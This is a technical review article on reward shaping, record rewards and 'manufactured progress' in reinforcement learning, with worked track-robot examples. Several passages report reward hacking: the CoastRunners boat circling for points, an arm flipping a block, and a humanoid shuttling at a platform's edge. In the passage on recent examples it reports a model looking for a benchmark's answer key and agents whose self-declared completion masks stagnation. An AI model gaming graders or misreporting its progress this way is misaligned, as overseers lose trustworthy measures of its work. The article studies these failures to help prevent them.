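# Progress rewards for AI agents and the problem of manufactured progress

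## What progress rewards are and how they can mislead

A progress reward gives a learning system credit for getting closer to a goal, not only for reaching it. Designers use such rewards to train robots, game-playing programs and language models that write software, and they use similar measures to decide which of several versions of a program to keep. But a measure of progress can rise even when the system is no closer to completing the task.

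OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by moving around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it learned to turn in a large circle and knock them over just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

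*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a progression from exploits like this one, which early algorithms found more or less by accident, to models that reason explicitly about fooling a grader. The boat was a simple system, but it is still the easiest example of the problem to understand, because the exploit doesn't depend on what the agent knew or intended.

### A robot on a ten-metre track

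The boat learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. A smaller example is a robot on a straight track ten metres long. It starts at zero, and at each step it can move one metre forward or back, or stay put. Its job is to be at the far end when time runs out after twenty steps.

The agent is the program that chooses the moves. The state, written s, describes the situation at a given moment; here it is just the robot's position. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. After each step, the agent receives a number called the reward. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

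Designers often give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives on the tenth step counts for about 0.39. The sums below use γ = 1, meaning no discount, unless otherwise noted.

### Why designers pay for progress

The obvious reward for the track is one point for ending at the far end and nothing otherwise. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so it may never earn that point, and it can't learn from the reward until it does. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) isolates this difficulty in a small environment, a chain of n states with a right and a wrong action in each. A wrong action ends the episode, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. Random actions reach it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which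 is a tolerable 1 in 1,024 for ten steps but less than 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred.

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) described a task in which an agent flips one bit per step in a row of n bits until the row matches a target. The agent loses one point for every step that doesn't reach the target. They argue that standard algorithms are bound to fail beyond about 40 bits because they never receive any other reward. In their experiment, a standard deep-learning agent solved the task only up to 13 bits.

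Language-model agents have the same problem. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt one task several times and reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. With success probability p and G attempts, this happens with probability (1 − p)^G. According to *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), with eight attempts per group, the model learns nothing from 66 percent of groups when it succeeds 5 percent of the time, and from 92 percent when it succeeds 1 percent of the time. Even when one attempt in a group succeeds, near misses and hopeless attempts receive the same score. *T1* (2026), which describes training a model to work in a computer terminal, reports the same problem. Complete successes were too rare to learn from,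 so the developers rewarded each attempt according to the number of checks it satisfied.

Other remedies keep the plain success-or-failure reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues replayed failed attempts as if the agent's end state had been the goal. Their agent then solved rows of up to 50 bits, and in robot-arm tasks it did better with the plain reward than with one shaped to guide it. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model supply a short stretch of work partway through a failed attempt. With this method, the learner came to solve 18.9 percent of the software tasks it had failed at first, compared with 8.1 percent under GRPO. The first remedy needs a task in which other end states can stand in as goals, and the second needs a stronger model. A progress reward needs only some way to score a half-finished job, which explains much of its appeal.

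### Five ways to pay for the same progress

We call that score the progress measure, Φ(s). It is higher the further the task has advanced in state s. On the track, Φ(s) is the robot's position in metres. In Hu and colleagues' work, it is a weighted sum of checks on the agent's files. This sum ranges from 0 to 1 and falls if the agent destroys finished work.

Φ can be turned into a reward in several ways. The crudest is to reward its level, giving the agent Φ(s) at every step. A difference reward is the change in Φ from one step to the next, so steps backward are penalized. A record reward is given only when Φ passes its best value so far. A milestone reward is given for reaching a listed point, usually once. A keep-if-better loop works on whole programs instead of single steps. It proposes a change to the program, scores the result, and keeps the change only if it beats the score of the incumbent,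 the loop's current best version.

The robot could make three different runs of twenty steps each. In the straight run, the only one that does the job, it drives to the far end and waits there. In the second, it shuttles between zero and one metre. In the third, it touches the far end and drives back to the start.

| Payment rule | Straight run | Back and forth | Touch and return |
|---|---|---|---|
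| Level, at every step | 155 | 10 | 100 |
| Change (difference reward) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Change, forward steps only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New record, per metre | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Milestones at 5 m and 10 m, 5 points each, once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep-if-better, score = final position | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the level ranks the runs sensibly here, but the agent earns reward for time spent in good states, not for arriving. If reaching the far end stopped the episode, the straight run would earn 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. A robot that halted at nine metres and stayed there until time ran out would earn 45 on the way and 99 while waiting, 144 in all. An agent trained on this reward therefore has an incentive to stop just short of the finish.

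The difference reward avoids this because its sum telescopes. In (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ₂₀ − Φ₁₉), every intermediate term cancels, which leaves Φ₂₀ − Φ₀. The total depends only on the starting and final values, so wandering adds nothing. Hu and colleagues use this kind of reward. Their progress rewards sum to a quarter of the final Φ, and a passing solution receives a full point on top of that, so no failed attempt can outscore a complete one.

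But the cancellation fails if the designer rewards forward steps and doesn't penalize backward ones. The shuttling robot then earns as much as the straight run after twenty steps and twice as much after forty. Discounting also prevents full cancellation. With γ = 0.9, going to the far end and back earns about 4.2 points under the difference reward, because the gains come early and the losses late. Potential-based shaping corrects this by giving a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a step from s to s′.

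Records and one-time milestones stop the robot from earning rewards by shuttling back and forth, since ground it has already covered earns nothing the second time. But the robot also keeps its full reward if it reaches the far end and then goes back. This is fine if it only has to press a switch at the far end, but not if it must still be there when the run ends, because the agent then gets all ten points despite failing the task.

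The milestone rule must give points for each flag only once. If flags gave points on every arrival, a robot that shuttled between four and five metres would reach the five-metre flag eight times in twenty steps and score 40 points, compared with 10 for the straight run. The boat in the lagoon exploited its targets in the same way. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the targets acted as a shaping reward, an extra reward on the way to the goal, which changed which policy was best because it was not potential-based.

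### Four routes to manufactured progress

Manufactured progress is a rise in the progress measure without a matching rise in what the designer wanted it to measure. The term does not imply intent. Manufactured progress arises in four main ways, which require different fixes.

The shuttling robot earns rewards by *undoing and redoing work*. Each forward step is real, but the robot keeps earning rewards for the same metre. This is possible whenever a rule rewards gains without counting the losses between them, or rewards the agent again for something it has already done.

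*Raising the reading without the substance* exploits a flaw in Φ itself. Suppose the robot's position is calculated by counting wheel turns. If the robot spins its wheels on the spot, the reading can rise by ten metres while the robot stays still. Even the difference reward gives full reward for this, because telescoping only guarantees that the rewards add up to the reading. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent raised that face by flipping the red block upside down.

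Recent examples differ in whether the agent had anything like a plan. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports training tasks that required image understanding but gave the model no working way to do it, so plausible inventions could earn reward as "false progress". An audit of 4,352 attempts confirmed four cases of cheating, all on the same task, which the developers attributed mainly to faulty tasks and graders rather than strategic deception by the model. Rogero cites an Anthropic analysis that found behavior more like planning in Claude Opus 4.6. On a web-research benchmark, the model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key, succeeding twice and failing sixteen times. Measures of progress can also become unreliable when agents grade themselves. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) uses "progress mirage" for loops in which an agent's own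 verdicts that it has finished are taken as results while real outcomes stagnate.

*Keeping luck as if it were gain* can happen without an agent exploiting the reward. Suppose the track is slippery, and every version of the robot's program ends at five, six or seven metres with equal chance. The current version scored six. A keep-if-better loop now tries ten changes that do nothing, running each one once. The chance that at least one of them scores seven is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98 percent. If one does, the loop keeps it and logs an improvement of one metre, even though the robot is no better than before.

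Such a loop could also favour programs that exploit the score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which selects agents by a numeric grade, considers this risk but reports less cheating on a family of tasks outside the selection benchmark, where the rate fell from 55 percent for the starting agent to 32 percent for a later one. The experiment doesn't identify which of the many rewrites caused the drop, so it is weak evidence that cheating would fall in other loops.

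*Lowering the baseline* means reducing the starting score from which a designer measures improvement. For example, a designer might reward a robot for how much farther it gets in its final run than in a practice run. If it covers nine metres in practice and ten in the final, it earns one point. If it stops at two metres in practice, it earns eight points for the same final run. The final distance is measured accurately, but the low practice score inflates the improvement.

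### When a proxy is hackable

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The term covers much of the above, though not lucky draws. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of when a proxy, the reward used in training, can be hacked. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy gives the first a higher expected return and the true reward gives the second a higher one. Otherwise they are unhackable.

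Suppose the true reward on the track is the robot's final position. A robot that touches the end and returns to the start gets 10 from the record reward and 0 from the true reward, while one that drives nine metres and stops gets 9 from both. So the record reward is hackable. The undiscounted difference reward isn't, since its return is the final position, but that holds only because Φ on this track measures exactly what the designer wants. If Φ counted wheel turns instead of metres, the difference reward would be hackable too.

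Very few proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including random ones, and neither reward is constant, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. They call their definition arguably too strict, and add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because training may never find the policies that exploit the proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the condition clearly too restrictive. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it would be under the base policy. This definition fits the boat example fairly well. Among people trying to win the race, higher scores presumably go with better racing,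 and the correlation broke only once an agent was trained on the score alone.

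## Rewards for each step forward

The shuttling robot earned full reward while making no overall progress because the rule credited its forward steps and ignored its backward ones. Researchers found this flaw long before the boat race. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first the agent earned reward for heading towards the goal and received no penalty for heading away from it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

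Suppose a bicycle earned one point for each metre it moved closer to a distant goal and lost nothing for moving away. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres would take it 40 metres closer and then 40 metres back, earning 40 points. That is only about a third of a point per metre ridden, compared with a full point on the direct route. But the bicycle could keep circling and earning points indefinitely, while a direct ride would end at the goal.

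Klassen reduces the problem to a short chain of positions leading to a goal. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every forward step. A forward step then earns 2 points and a backward step still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. Subtracting another 3 points for each backward step removes this gain, because going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything. A larger reward at the goal wouldn't help, because the agent can always go forward and back once more before collecting it.

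### Why the sum cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this repair into a general method in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The method, potential-based shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the main reward at each step, where Φ is called the potential.

Take an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃. With discounting, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

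The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of T steps the sum is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The bracket includes γ because the agent gets the credit for reaching a state one step before the deduction for leaving it. Without γ, discounting would make the deduction count for less than the credit.

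The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, which it doesn't choose. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task that does end, the designer has to remove it. Every policy's expected return then shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same. Single steps around a loop may still earn positive rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

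The same result holds at each decision along the way. Write Q*(s, a) for the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

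Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, and its solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the best action doesn't change. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Without discounting, this is because two routes between the same two states can earn different bonuses if the added reward isn't a difference in potential, and in some task the route with the larger bonus will be the worse one. Bahrpeyma cautions that the converse means only that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment, not that every other bonus is harmful.

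### The last state

A time limit is enough to break the guarantee. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that when an episode stops at step T, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) is left over in the return. The agent's policy affects which state it ends in, so the agent can increase its return by ending in a state with a high potential.

Suppose the robot on the ten-metre track earns 5 points for being at a charging dock, two metres from the start, when time runs out. The designer has misjudged the layout and uses distance from the start as Φ. Without discounting, a robot that stops at the dock earns 5 + 2 = 7 points and one that drives to the far end earns 10, so adding the progress reward has changed which behaviour scores highest.

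The standard remedy, due to Grześ (2017), is to set Φ to zero in every final state. The last step then cancels all the credit the robot has built up, so stopping at the dock earns 5 and driving past it earns nothing. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that Φ must also be zero in the final state of an episode that runs out of time. Bahrpeyma adds that when a program learns Φ from data, the designer has to set it to zero in final states explicitly.

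The theorem holds for any potential, including a badly wrong one, so it also protects against a faulty Φ as long as the main reward is sound. The robot that spins its wheels gets ten metres of credit from its wheel counter, then loses it all on the last step. If the main reward depends on the robot's true position, spinning gains nothing overall.

But the repayment removes partial credit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that when only reaching the goal earns a reward, setting the final potentials to zero gives every failed attempt the same return. Its method leaves the final potentials in place. Fully repaid shaping is useless for learners that compare whole attempts, as GRPO does, because with no discount it adds the same constant to every attempt from the same start. Hu and colleagues' progress rewards depend on the final Φ, so they separate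 near misses from hopeless attempts, but they give up the guarantee.

### What the theorem leaves open

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the main reward, whatever that reward is. If the main reward is the boat's score and circling in the lagoon maximizes it, circling remains the best policy after shaping. Müller and Kudenko show that, in a task with a goal, the main reward must also provide the incentive to end at the goal rather than somewhere else, because shaping cannot.

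The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning either. In principle, the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state. With that potential, optimal actions earn zero and all others earn less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Ng and colleagues approximated this on a grid where the agent lost 1 point per step and moved in the intended direction 80 percent of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate how many points the agent would lose getting there, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

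Müller and Kudenko tried the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Their learner kept a running estimate of the return from each action, and its success depended on the initial values of those estimates. When they all started at 1, or all at −1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took much longer to become stable, and starting at 0.01 removed that delay. The slightly positive value let the agent distinguish an action it had found to be optimal, which earned zero, from one it had never tried.

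*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) makes this sensitivity less surprising. It proves that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose estimates start at the values of Φ, so shaping in effect sets the learner's initial estimates. The proof covers learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for neural networks.

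Individual rewards can also penalise progress or favour moving away from the goal. With γ = 0.9 and position as the potential, the robot earns 0.9 for its first metre but 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for its tenth. On a longer track, it would earn −0.1 for the eleventh. If the designer instead uses minus the remaining distance as the potential, a robot ten metres from the goal earns 0.9 × (−11) + 10 = 0.1 for stepping backward. The rewards still add up correctly over a whole episode, but a learner early in training hasn't yet learned those totals and can be misled by the individual rewards.

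One of Müller and Kudenko's experiments shows how this can go wrong. Each step on a grid lost the agent 1 point, and they shifted the potential by a constant so that shaping would cancel that penalty. With γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of zero, the shift is −20. Final states had to keep a potential of zero, so any ending earned a shaping reward of about 20 points, including a time-out far from the goal. In some runs, the agent got stuck and kept returning to a place where time had run out before. The theorem implies that the agent should eventually find the goal with unlimited training, but in these runs it didn't find it within the training allowed.

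### Small changes that make laps pay

The cancellation works only if every loss counts in full. For example, a robot might be able to retreat ten metres in a single step but advance only one metre at a time. A lap of one retreat and ten advances ends where it began. The table gives the undiscounted reward for a lap.

| Reward for each step | Retreat | Ten advances | Whole lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in metres | −10 | +10 | 0 |
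| Change, with losses at half rate | −5 | +10 | 5 |
| Change, limited to between −1 and +1 | −1 | +10 | 9 |
| Sign of the change | −1 | +10 | 9 |
| Positive changes only | 0 | +10 | 10 |

The rule that uses the sign penalizes retreat, so a designer could easily mistake it for a difference reward. But it counts steps instead of metres, so the agent gains reward by going back quickly and returning slowly. Limiting the size of each reward, which engineers often do to keep training stable, has the same effect here.

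Leaving out γ is a subtler mistake. The plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the correct shaping term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so in a discounted task it also adds a small reward for the level of Φ. With γ = 0.99 and Φ(s′) = 9, this extra reward is only 0.09 per step, but it can favour lingering in a good state over finishing.

Language models that write reward functions can make similar mistakes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports that its generated rewards omit the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation, so they carry no guarantee. The paper's main concern is bonuses that recur at every step, which can lead an agent to prolong an episode or put off finishing.

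### A humanoid at the platform's edge

A recent robotics experiment produced laps much like those in the table. In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to climb onto platforms between 0.55 and 0.85 metres high, the tallest higher than its legs are long. They compared several rewards for the task. With two of these, "Direction" and "Increment", the robot got stuck at the platform's edge, where it kept retreating abruptly and then advancing slowly.

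The "Direction" reward is the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction of the goal, multiplied by 8. The cosine is 1 for movement straight towards the goal and −1 for movement straight away from it, whatever the speed, as in the sign rule from the table. A lap with one step of fast retreat and ten steps of slow advance therefore loses 8 points and earns 80, a net gain of 72.

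"Increment" is more puzzling because the main text and the appendix define it differently. The main text describes it as the change in the robot's distance from the goal. Those changes would cancel out if the robot stepped back and returned, so it should gain nothing. In the appendix, the robot earns 4 points whenever its centre of mass is further forward than at the previous step, and another 4 whenever its lower body is higher. The size of the movement doesn't matter, and the robot loses no points for retreating. Ten slow steps forward earn at least 40 points, and the robot can earn them again after a quick retreat.

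The formula also stops giving rewards once the robot reaches the goal. The robot could therefore earn points indefinitely for approaching the platform, but climbing onto it would end them. One would expect an agent maximizing this reward to retreat abruptly and advance slowly, since this fits as many rewarded steps as possible into an episode.

This makes the experiment good evidence against fixed rewards for forward steps, but it provides little evidence about true difference rewards, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. The robot did learn to climb with their own reward, which penalizes every step that fails to beat the best position so far.

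### Potentials with a memory

Later work keeps the cancellation but allows Φ to depend on more than the current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the state with the history h of all states visited so far. The added reward becomes γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), where h′ is the history after the next step. Φ can then reflect which subgoals the agent has reached, and in what order, even if the current state doesn't reveal this.

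Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, are harder to fit into this form and can change which policy is best. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes this point about two such bonuses, E3B and NovelD. Generalized Reward Matching, one of the methods that Bahrpeyma reviews, solves the problem by subtracting every bonus from the agent's reward before the episode ends. The amount subtracted grows to offset discounting. With γ = 0.9, a 1-point bonus requires a subtraction of 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9 points, ten steps later. The bonus still encourages early exploration, but the agent can't gain from novelty over the whole episode.

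However, taking back the full bonus may weaken the incentive it provides. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) introduces a method that instead adjusts a bonus when, by the learner's estimates, it would make a worse action look better than the best one. According to Bahrpeyma, the method preserved the benefit of exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards, while earlier corrections did no better than having no bonus. Its guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it assumes that training eventually settles on a stable policy.

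A potential can change during training, as long as each step uses the old version for the state the agent leaves and the new version for the state it enters. If an update raises the potential at five metres from 5 to 7 while the robot stands still, the robot gains 2 points without discounting. When it moves on, the program subtracts 7 instead of 5, which cancels the gain. If the program mixes versions in any other way, for example by recalculating stored experience only for the states the agent enters, the terms no longer cancel.

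*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate progress from videos of experts and uses that estimate as the potential. It also trains the network to be less confident about unfamiliar states. But its training loop uses the shaping term as the reward itself instead of adding it to a separate task reward, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy under that reward completes the task.

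## Rewards for beating the best so far

To compare each position with the best one so far, as Wang and colleagues' climbing reward does, a program needs only one extra number, the highest value of Φ so far in the episode. Call it M, and set it to Φ(s₀) at the start. For a record reward, the program then does two things after each step:

1. It gives the agent a reward of max(Φ(s′) − M, 0).
2. If Φ(s′) is greater than M, it replaces M with Φ(s′).

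Suppose the robot on the ten-metre track drives to four metres, backs up to one and then drives to six. It earns 4 points on the first leg, nothing while it backs up or returns to four metres, and 2 points for the last two metres. The total is 6, the farthest point it reached. Each reward equals the rise in M, so the sum over an episode of T steps telescopes:

(M₁ − M₀) + (M₂ − M₁) + … + (M_T − M_{T−1}) = M_T − M₀.

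The agent's total reward is the highest value it reached minus the starting value. A record reward is therefore a difference reward applied to the running maximum M. Since M never falls, the agent earns nothing for returning to values it has already reached.

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same rule by starting from the goal. Their agent should maximize the largest number in a series, and they look for a reward at each step that adds up to that number. They prove that, without discounting, a policy's expected total under this reward equals its expected maximum. With discounting, the agent still earns nothing for covering old ground, but it earns more for a new metre covered early than for one covered late.

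### From a video game to robot hands

In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) used a record reward in a benchmark based on the Sonic the Hedgehog video games. The benchmark's own score depends on horizontal position, so moving right earns points and moving left loses them. Reaching the end of a level is worth 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed. But some levels force the player to turn back. In one part of Labyrinth Zone, an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to go left and then make up the lost ground.

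Without discounting, the losses and gains on this detour would cancel. But one of the agents used a discount factor of 0.99 with about 15 steps per second. The losses come first and count almost in full, while a reward 20 seconds away counts for about 5 percent of its value and one 30 seconds away for about 1 percent.

Nichol and colleagues therefore trained their agents on changes in the maximum horizontal position, so agents lost no reward for backtracking. They report a sizable improvement in performance, but note that the new reward still gives no information about when or how to turn back. The best agent trained only on the test levels scored about 2,749, compared with 7,438 for human players.

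In robotics, progress often means a shrinking distance, so the program stores the smallest distance instead of the highest position. Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023), in *DexPBT*, trained simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands to pick up objects and move them to a target. Their reward for approaching something is

α × max(d_closest − d, 0),

where d is the current distance, d_closest is the smallest distance so far and α is a weight. One reward of this kind draws the hand to the object. Another, which starts once the hand has lifted the object, draws the object to its target. If the object starts 40 centimetres from the target, the agent can earn at most 0.4α for the approach, however long the attempt lasts. It gains nothing by hovering just short of the target.

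The lifting stage in between doesn't have this protection. Until the object is 15 centimetres above the table, the agent earns a reward at every step in proportion to the object's height. An agent that held the object at 14 centimetres would keep earning this reward, while one that lifted it to 15 would lose the reward but get a one-time bonus and move to the next stage. The design therefore relies on the bonus and later rewards being worth more than what the agent could earn by holding the object just below 15 centimetres.

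*SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum et al., 2026) adapts the closest-distance reward to train a robot hand to use tools such as hammers and markers. The hand has to move a tool through a sequence of target positions and orientations, and it earns a large bonus for reaching each one. The stored distance resets whenever a new target appears. Resetting a record can let an agent earn reward for the same progress again, but here a reset happens only after the agent reaches the current target. The trained system performed well in 120 trials with 12 real tools, without further training on those tools. The trials tested the whole system, so they show that the reward can work but not how much it contributed.

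The measure can be novelty instead of distance. *ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a robot hand for touching an object in unfamiliar ways. Each finger touching the object scores 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier contacts between that finger and that region of the object in similar situations. A first touch scores 1, a fourth 0.5 and a hundredth 0.1. The program averages the scores over all the fingers and rewards the hand only when the average beats its best so far in the episode.

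Under the record rule, the reward favours new combinations of contacts over a series of new touches by one finger. If one finger of a four-fingered hand touches a new region, the score is 0.25. If that finger then touches another new region, the score is 0.25 again, so the hand earns nothing. To earn more, it has to use several fingers at once.

In seven simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues' method succeeded 86 percent of the time on average, compared with 58 percent for the task reward alone. It reached 88 percent on retrieving an object from a walled space, where all four alternatives scored zero. Success fell when either the reward for contact or a second reward that guides the fingers towards the object was removed. But the remaining reward still used the record rule, so this is stronger evidence for rewarding new contacts than for the rule itself. Liu and colleagues warn that the method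 is less suited to tasks with repeated movements, because the necessary contacts soon stop being new.

All of these designs reset the record at least once per episode. If the record carried over, an agent that had once reached the far end of the track would earn nothing for reaching it again, and training would stop reinforcing the behaviour.

### A penalty for every step without a record

Wang and colleagues' reward has no positive values. At each step, the agent receives

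0 if it beats its best so far, and −1 otherwise.

For climbing, this rule applies separately to the forward position of the robot's centre of mass and the height of its lower body, with a penalty of 4 points each. Neither penalty applies while the robot meets the goal condition, with its lower body above the platform's edge and its centre of mass past the edge.

The robot climbed up in 98.8 percent of 1,000 simulated trials. A real robot succeeded in 44 of 45 attempts on platforms 0.6 to 0.8 metres high. The robot also learned to climb down, stand up and lie down with the same kind of reward, with simulated success rates of at least 99.5 percent. The largest contact force in a simulated climb averaged 638 newtons, with a spread of 479. A separate penalty for hard contact begins at 500 newtons, so the robot often incurred some of that penalty.

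The alternatives failed in different ways. A reward for matching a set forward speed left the robot stuck at the edge, where it needed to vary its speed to climb. A bonus for unfamiliar states, combined with a reward for success, didn't lead the robot to the right sequence of movements. The two rewards for forward movement produced the back-and-forth motion described earlier.

A reward for closeness to the goal was more informative. It gave the robot 8/(1 + d²) points per step, or 4 points at a distance of one metre and 8 at the goal. Arriving a step sooner could therefore be worth several points, which encouraged the robot to rush. With the full penalty for hard contact, the robot couldn't balance speed and safety well enough to succeed. When Wang and colleagues cut that penalty to a tenth, the robot reached the goal by throwing its whole body onto the platform, with impacts and joint torques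 that they considered unsafe for a real robot.

Wang and colleagues used the same weights and training settings for every reward in the comparison, apart from the reduced contact penalty, so some alternatives might have done better with their own tuning. They also didn't test a record reward proportional to the size of the improvement, like Petrenko and colleagues', so the results can't separate the benefit of storing the best position from the benefit of ignoring how far the robot moves.

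### What the learner needs to know

Suppose the robot is three metres along the track. A step forward earns 1 point if three metres is its best so far, but nothing if it has already been to seven. The same action in the same state can therefore earn different rewards, which violates the Bellman equation's assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to future rewards. To restore this property, the designer has to include the robot's best distance so far in the state.

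Petrenko and colleagues give both the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates future rewards, the closest distance so far. Wang and colleagues give the best position so far only to the critic. Their actor receives the current position, but its inputs don't always show whether a step will set a record. This may matter little for climbing, where the robot should try to get onto the platform either way, but in other tasks the best action depends on the record.

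In maximum-reward reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes the largest reward in an episode instead of the sum. *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) focuses on drug discovery, where a program builds molecules through a series of chemical reactions. The best molecule may appear in the middle of the series, and a chemist can use it whatever comes later.

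They illustrated the difference with a grid of gold mines. One route yields 27.5 points in total, but no mine on it is worth more than 6. Another yields 26.8 but includes a mine worth 9. In all ten runs, a standard learner took the first route and a maximum-reward learner took the second.

To train the second learner, Gottipati and colleagues replaced the sum in the Bellman equation with a maximum:

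Q(s, a) = E[max(r, γQ(s′, a′))].

Here r corresponds to Φ, because it gives the value of the current point, not the improvement. This equation is reliable only when the environment and the policy are both deterministic. This is because the average of r + G, where G is the later return, is r plus the average of G, but the average of max(r, G) is not generally the maximum of r and the average of G.

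*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows how the equation can lead to the wrong policy. An agent first receives a 6. It can then gamble on an equal chance of 12 or 0, or take a safer option with an equal chance of 9 or 7. The gamble averages 6 and the safer option averages 8, so the equation gives max(6, 6) = 6 for the gamble and max(6, 8) = 8 for the safer option. But because the agent already has a 6, its highest value after the gamble will be either 12 or 6, an average of 9, which beats the safer option's 8. Without the initial 6, the safer option would be better.

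Record rewards correctly favor the gamble. The agent earns 6 for the first step. The gamble then adds 6 or nothing, for an average total of 9, while the safer option adds 3 or 1, for an average total of 8. An ordinary Bellman equation can handle these sums if the state includes the best value so far.

Veviurko and colleagues use a similar remedy. They add a variable y for the best reward so far and learn the expected value of max(y, G) for each state and each y. After a reward r, the new y is max(r, y)/γ. Dividing by γ offsets the discount on later rewards, so the earlier best remains comparable with them. In a maze where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's chosen one, this method solved the task, while a learner based on the earlier equation was highly inconsistent.

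The method also learned to push and slide a puck to a target with a simulated robot arm, using the distance to the target as a penalty. The standard version of the same algorithm failed to learn either task. However, the standard version added up the penalty at every step, so the experiment compares a maximum with a level reward rather than a difference reward. The experiment also counted an episode as a success if the puck reached the target at any time, so a puck that slid across the target and off the other side would have passed.

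The gamble also illustrates how record rewards favour risk. A bad outcome can't lower the record, so only the chance of beating it matters. Favouring risk is useful in a search for one good molecule, but it can be harmful if the agent has to finish in a good state.

### What the record leaves out

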